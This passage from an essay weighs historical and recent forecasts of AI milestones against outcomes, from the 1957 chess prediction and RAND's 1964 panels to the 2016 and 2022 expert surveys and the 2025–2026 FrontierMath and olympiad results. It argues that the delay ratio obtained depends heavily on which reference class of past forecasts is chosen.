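The RAND study allows a comparison because it used the same method to forecast dates for rockets, medicine and energy. Several of those dates were very accurate. The space panel expected a global system of communication satellites in 1968, and one was complete in 1969. Judging by the neighboring items in its list, the panel expected people to land on the Moon between 1968 and 1970, and they landed in 1969. The science panel gave 2000 as the date when it would be possible to correct some hereditary defects by changing genes. That year, French doctors reported restoring the immune systems of infants with an inherited disease by giving them a working copy of the faulty gene.

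Other dates were as far off as any in AI. The science panel expected controlled fusion power in 1986 and useful control over regional weather in 1990. Neither has arrived, so their ratios are at least 2.8 and 2.4. Gordon and Helmer also pictured a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people landing on Mars by 2000.

In this small sample, AI lagged other technologies most on the items expected soonest. Most of the other technologies due by the mid-1970s arrived roughly on time, while translation took decades longer than the panels expected. Funding may be part of the reason. Gordon and Helmer suggest that the space panel agreed so closely on near-term forecasts because its members knew the official timetable. The Moon landing had a budget and a deadline, whereas American funding for machine translation collapsed two years after the study. For items due in the 1980s and 1990s, AI looks no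 worse than the rest. The machine that passes IQ tests came about 35 years late, and fusion power, already 40 years late, has yet to arrive.

These experts expected inventions too soon, but they did not make that error in every forecast. The population panel underestimated growth, expecting about 5.1 billion people in 2000 when there were about 6.1 billion. The study described 8 billion as possible by 2100, and the population reached that number in 2022.

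### How unresolved items distort the average

Six of the nine items in the automation table have a fulfilment date. Their average delay is 15 years, using the midpoint of each range. Including the three unresolved items at their minimum delays raises the average to at least 21 years.

Scoring each forecast as a hit or a miss at a fixed date avoids the need for minimum delays, but it measures only how often forecasters were wrong, not how long people had to wait. Albright's judges looked at which innovations had arrived, so a forecast that missed by a year and one that may never come true could both count as failures.

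As with Good's 1970 forecast, a distant date keeps the ratio low for now. The brain–computer link has a ratio of only 1.3 so far, but that will rise to 3.0 if the link takes until 2100.

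## Testing the list of early arrivals against the older record

Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s mostly expected AI milestones too soon. People who argue that AI tends to arrive early cite a list of newer cases, nearly all from the past ten years. Sceptics object that this list leaves out everything that came late. Testing this objection requires forecasts that weren't selected after their outcomes were known, and a reason to treat forecasts from 1957 and 2025 as part of the same sample.

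### What is on the list

Go, a board game with about 250 possible moves per turn, usually comes first. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that the best programs played like very strong amateurs. The three had worked on a leading program and expected machines to match the best players "eventually". Rémi Coulom, who wrote another leading program, guessed that year that it would take ten years. David Levy, who had won the 1968 chess bet, expected it in about 2035, as he recalls in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. But in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

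There is rather little evidence of what people expected for Go. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that "many" had predicted it would take at least another ten years. Demis Hassabis (2026) writes that AlphaGo came a decade before many experts thought possible, but he runs the company that built it. These are scattered guesses, and people recalled some of them only after they knew the result.

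Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, are much better documented. In 2022 a tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance by 2025 and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. A forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, slightly worse than the score for being 95% sure in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion by 1967.

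The third item is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in August 2025 he forecast that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the forecasting panel he had joined, but models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

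Todd also cites a survey from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months after the survey. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert on Todd's panel was closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040.

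| Milestone | Forecast | Reached | Delay (years) | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a top Go player | About 2024 (Coulom, 2014) | 2016 | −8 | 0.2 |
| Beating a top Go player | About 2035 (Levy, date uncertain) | 2016 | −19 | Unknown |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% or 8.6% chance by 2025 (made in 2022) | 2025 | None (no single date) | None |
| 32% on FrontierMath | End of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | By end of 2025 | −1 or earlier | At most 0.3 |
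| A problem like the Millennium ones | About 2054 (survey, 2024) | 2026 | −28 | 0.06 |

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by the type of person who made them. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only a little, since things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

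That gives the company heads a delay ratio between 1 and 3, with the upper end not far below the 1957 chess forecast's ratio of 4. Their errors look small in years because their forecasts covered short periods. So people who build AI still predicted advances a little too early, as Simon did, while outside observers predicted them too late.

By Todd's account, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, also did well. Events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. Yet even *AI 2027* forecast annualised revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

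Todd included his own forecasts, which makes his scoring more credible than a list of other people's mistakes. Of the five formal forecasts he made in August 2025, three were within his stated range and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He says this was partly because he assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to the older, slower trend. He also says he thought about test scores in the wrong way. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%, so a low score can be only a few doublings from a high one.

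Eighteen months is still a short period, and AI progress during it was unusually fast. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, but lists of surprises leave out correct predictions like this one.

### The objection, premise by premise

The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. People put milestones on the modern list because they came early.
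2. The full record contains at least as many that came late.
3. The old forecasts and the new ones are similar enough to count in one sample.
4. So anyone who relies on the list will overestimate how often AI arrives early.

The argument needs premise 3 only if most of the late arrivals are old. If the past ten years had produced as many late milestones as early ones, the conclusion would follow without the 1957 forecasts.

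### Questions that people fixed in advance

Premise 1 is plainly true of Go and the olympiad, which became famous as surprises. Looking at sets of questions written before the results were known would show how much this matters.

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when each of 32 milestones would have a 50% chance of having been reached. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored their median answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come early and six were late. Judging by his table, another five came within a year of the forecast. For example, AI transcribed speech as well as a person four years earlier than forecast, and wrote a high-school history essay in 2023, as forecast. The researchers also gave a range of dates they were 90% sure of for each milestone, and they missed only once, because AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the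 video game Angry Birds, which they had been almost certain would happen by 2023.

The sample contains six early milestones and six late ones, and the general tendency in either direction was close to zero. A list of only the early milestones, or only the late ones, would not show this.

#### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new group expected and none came late. This is weaker evidence of early arrival than it looks, for three reasons.

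The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 Alexander could find milestones that had arrived early but none that were late. Scoring forecasts before their due dates counts those that underestimated the pace of progress but cannot yet count those that overestimated it. Some of Todd's comparisons have the same problem, because he was scoring forecasts for the end of 2026 in October.

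ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended, met five of the nine early milestones by itself. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. That was a very large error, but because one system met all five, it was closer to one error than to five.

Some of the other milestones had already happened. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the median forecast in 2022 was that a machine would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. This mismatch shows how little some respondents knew about work outside their speciality, and it is a poor guide to how fast AI moves.

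Alexander suggests that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem, regardless of the date. The typical forecast date moved only three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. If people keep saying "six years" about a problem that somebody solves in 2023, the forecasts made in 2016 will look much more accurate than those made in 2022.

#### Tournaments and a yearly survey

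In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress in which forecasters on the website Metaculus had money at stake. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts had no overall bias towards overestimating or underestimating progress, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers.

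Prieto doubts that all of these questions measured AI progress. The ones about computing power used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Without those questions, the tournament looks more like evidence for early arrival. Excluding them is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if someone had decided to do so before seeing the answers.

The 421 respondents to the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed were unusually optimistic. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated progress on a test of simple computer use, forecasting a score of 60% when models reached 72.6%. They overestimated progress on a test of repairing software, forecasting 88% when the result was 80.9%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue,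 about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share.

The survey's respondents gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and models scored 40.7%. Several months after they answered, Todd gave a lower figure for a date one year later. FrontierMath therefore counts as an early arrival against the forecasts of Todd and his panel, but not against this survey's.

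| Questions | Early or underestimated | About right | Late or overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, scored in 2023 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2022 survey, scored in 2023 | 9 | 0 | None possible yet |
| Metaculus tournament, 2019–2023 | Benchmarks | All questions pooled | Computing power, research papers |
| 2022 tournament, four AI benchmarks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey for 2025, five benchmarks | 2 | 2 | 1 |

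Defenders of the list can concede that someone chose its entries and still point to the left-hand column. Since about 2019, forecasters have underestimated progress on tests of AI capabilities more often than they have overestimated it. The blog Planned Obsolescence reached a similar conclusion about language models, whose progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

This is a good reply, but benchmarks are also a selection. Researchers write them for tasks that a computer can attempt and that are easy to mark, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train a model on. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. Nobody maintains a comparable set of tests for plumbing or nursing. The questions were chosen without hindsight, but they still over-represent the work AI has turned out to be good at.

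### Milestones that came late

Recent late arrivals are easy to find outside that kind of work. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021 and a machine to do telephone banking as well as a person by 2022. In 2023, Alexander counted neither as achieved. Patrick Levermore, who scored the same survey in AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), judged that text and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

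Game playing is on the slow side, even though Go made the list of early arrivals famous. In the survey, which came after AlphaGo's victory, researchers expected that by 2024 or 2025 a program would beat the best Go players after training on only about 50,000 games, roughly as many as a top player plays in a lifetime. AlphaGo had needed far more games, so someone who cares about how efficiently machines learn could count Go as slow.

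Driverless cars are the best-known late arrival of the period. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial service by 2021. It missed that date and shut down its self-driving venture in 2022. But Waymo was carrying members of the public in Phoenix without a driver in 2020. The announcement was therefore wrong about Ford, but it came true if read as a forecast that some company would run a driverless taxi service by 2021, although only in one city and in cars that still had steering wheels. Forecasts that such cars would be common by then were wrong.

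Defenders of the list can reply that the late milestones are only a few years late, while some of the early ones are decades early. The 2016 researchers gave a median date of 2066 for AI to prove new theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. AI did so in May 2026 with the unit distance result, 40 years early.

That comparison is unfair because nothing in the survey has had time to be 40 years late. In December 2026, a milestone due in 2020 can be at most about seven years late, whereas one due in 2066 could be up to 50 years early. Ratios of actual to forecast waiting time are less skewed, though the late ones are still minimums. The theorem forecast has a ratio of 0.2. Angry Birds, due in 2020 and still unmet in 2023, had a ratio of at least 7 ÷ 4, or about 1.8.

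Premise 2 is therefore true of the 2016 questions as they stood in 2023. It is probably false for questions about language, code and mathematics since 2022. Late arrivals may well be the majority over the whole period since 1954, but only if one counts the new forecasts together with the famous old ones and panels such as RAND's.

### Whether old and new forecasts belong in one sample

Some writers pool the two without much argument. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, describes a thirty-year cycle of dramatic success, philosophical criticism and then unexpected difficulty, which he finds around 1958, 1988 and 2018. But he puts Dreyfus's criticism under 1958, and *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* came out in 1965, which makes the first interval 23 years. If a third period of stagnation was due after 2018, it did not happen. Language models improved faster in the following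 years than most experts expected.

The table compares some of the forecasts in ways that might affect how wrong they were.

| Forecast | Who made it | Time allowed | Clear measure | Working method at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 1954 | Organiser of the research | 3–5 years | No | No |
| Chess champion, 1957 | Builders | 10 years | Yes | In outline, but computers were too slow |
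| Important theorem, 1957 | Builders | 10 years | No | Only for easy theorems |
| Any human work, 1960 | Builder | 20 years | No | No |
| Top-level Go, 2014 | Builder | About 10 years | Yes | In part |
| Olympiad gold, 2022 | Experts and superforecasters | 3 years | Yes | In part |
| 32% on FrontierMath, 2025 | Member of a panel | 1.4 years | Yes | Yes |

#### Builders and outsiders

The split Todd found between company heads and everyone else suggests that builders forecast dates that are too early and outsiders forecast dates that are too late. The older record only partly fits this pattern. The chess experts polled in 1989 fit it, since their dates were too late. The exceptions are RAND's 1964 panelists, most of whom did not build AI but whose dates were too early, and Coulom, who built Go programs but whose date was too late.

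The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A cautious temperament therefore can't fully explain why they underestimated AI.

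#### How far ahead they looked

Simon and Newell forecast ten years ahead, but the best recent evidence covers forecasts of one to three years. Prieto found no clear difference in accuracy between questions that ran for less than a year and those that ran for about two. That range is too narrow to show what happens over ten or twenty years. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short questions did not share a particular view about long-term dangers, so short-range accuracy doesn't tell us whose long-range forecasts to trust.

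This difference weakens both the case for multiplying a two-year forecast by a ratio from 1957 and the case for using FrontierMath as evidence that forecasts for 2045 are too slow.

#### A measure to extrapolate

A forecaster with a series of scores can extend the trend, as several people did for chess. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of continuing the current trend. The rule did well partly because many of the questions, including those outside AI, concerned things that change slowly. Todd's mistake on FrontierMath was also about which trend to extend.

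The 1957 forecasts about theorems and music, like the forecasts of general intelligence, were not tied to scores. They are much more like today's forecasts of human-level AI than forecasts of benchmark scores. The wording of such targets still matters a great deal. In the 2016 survey, the median date was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2138 when Grace asked about automating every occupation, which was defined in nearly the same way.

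#### A method that already works

The most important difference is probably that translation researchers had no working method in 1954, while Go programmers had one by 2014 and it was improving. Their programs played thousands of games to the end with random moves from the current position, then favoured the move that led to the most wins. For example, a move that led to wins in 73% of its random games would be favoured over one that led to wins in 54%. This method had brought quick gains from about 2005, then slower ones.

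Levy said 2035 because strong players often can't explain why one position is better than another, so he thought programmers would be unable to write the knowledge down. Bar-Hillel had assumed much the same about translation. AlphaGo learned to judge positions from examples and combined this with existing search methods. DeepMind also had far more money and computing power than the small teams whose results set the earlier trend.

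A working method doesn't guarantee an early arrival. Driverless cars could already handle many roads in 2016, but the remaining situations took much longer than Ford allowed. Still, once a method improves steadily with more computing power and data, forecasters who wait for a new idea tend to predict dates that are too late. Forecasts tend to be too early when they assume, as Simon and Newell did, that a missing idea will be found on schedule.

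The sceptic has a good reply for the broadest forecasts. Experts disagree about whether present methods lead all the way to human-level AI, so nobody can assume that a forecast of it belongs with FrontierMath rather than with "any work that a man can do". Premise 3 is weak for benchmarks over a year or two but much stronger for vague goals ten or twenty years away.

### How the reference class changes a three-year forecast

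A reference class is the set of past cases that someone chooses as the basis for judging a new one. Suppose that in December 2026 an expert says a certain milestone is three years away. The simplest correction is

corrected wait = 3 years × delay ratio of the reference class

The wait is 3 × 4 = 12 years using the ratio of about 4 from the 1957 chess forecast, and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 years, or about 11 months, using the ratio of 0.3 from Todd's FrontierMath forecast. The longer wait is about 13 times the shorter one.

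| Reference class | Delay ratio | Corrected wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1957 chess forecast | 4 | 12 years | End of 2038 |
| RAND's automation items, 1964 | 2 to about 3 | 6–9 years | 2032–2035 |
| Heads of AI companies, 2025–26 | 1–3 | 3–9 years | 2029–2035 |
| *AI 2027*, judged by its pace | 1.1–1.4 | 3.3–4.3 years | 2030–2031 |
| Todd on FrontierMath, 2025 | At most 0.3 | At most 11 months | By late 2027 |

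This is an illustration, not a forecast. Two of the rows rest on a single case each, and no one has shown that a ratio from one kind of milestone applies to another. The illustration does show that the answer depends more on the choice of row than on the expert's own figure of three years.

Mixing the classes still requires a choice of weights, which depends on a judgement about which cases are similar. If the old and the new ratio count equally, their geometric mean is √(4 × 0.3) ≈ 1.1 and the wait is 3.3 years, which makes the expert look nearly right. The wait is 6.3 years if the old ratio gets three quarters of the weight, and 1.7 years if it gets one quarter.

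Some choices are easier to defend than others, though. If the expert runs an AI company, the row for company heads is the natural place to start, and it gives no reason to shorten the three years. If the three-year forecast is a panel's median for a benchmark score, the recent record suggests a shorter wait, and there is little reason to use the 1957 forecasts.

### The sceptic's own list

The suspicion in premise 1 also applies to lists of failed predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its eleven forecasts by September 2026, with one hit, the olympiad gold, and four misses, a success rate of 20%. But the site, by its own description, logs the "loudest" public predictions, and people seldom make loud predictions that something will take a long time.

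All four misses are forecasts of fast progress, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and another that it would write 90% of code by then. A list of cautious forecasts would include different failures, such as Levy's forecast of 2035 for Go and the survey median of 2054 for a major mathematical problem. It could also include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI. Todd recalls that Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast of advances in mathematics as "pure fantasy" before those advances happened.

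A forecaster can appear on either kind of list, depending on which of his dates people quote. Levy recalls in HuffPost UK that he named 1997 as the year a program would beat the chess champion, which was right, but he doesn't mention that he answered 2014 in the 1989 poll.

The ledger also counts a late arrival as a miss, although by Todd's account company heads' forecasts usually did come true, up to a year late. One of the misses also depends on which deadline is used. In late 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. The ledger uses 2021 as the due date. But Hinton added that it might take ten years, which would put the deadline in late 2026, a few weeks after the ledger marked the forecast wrong.
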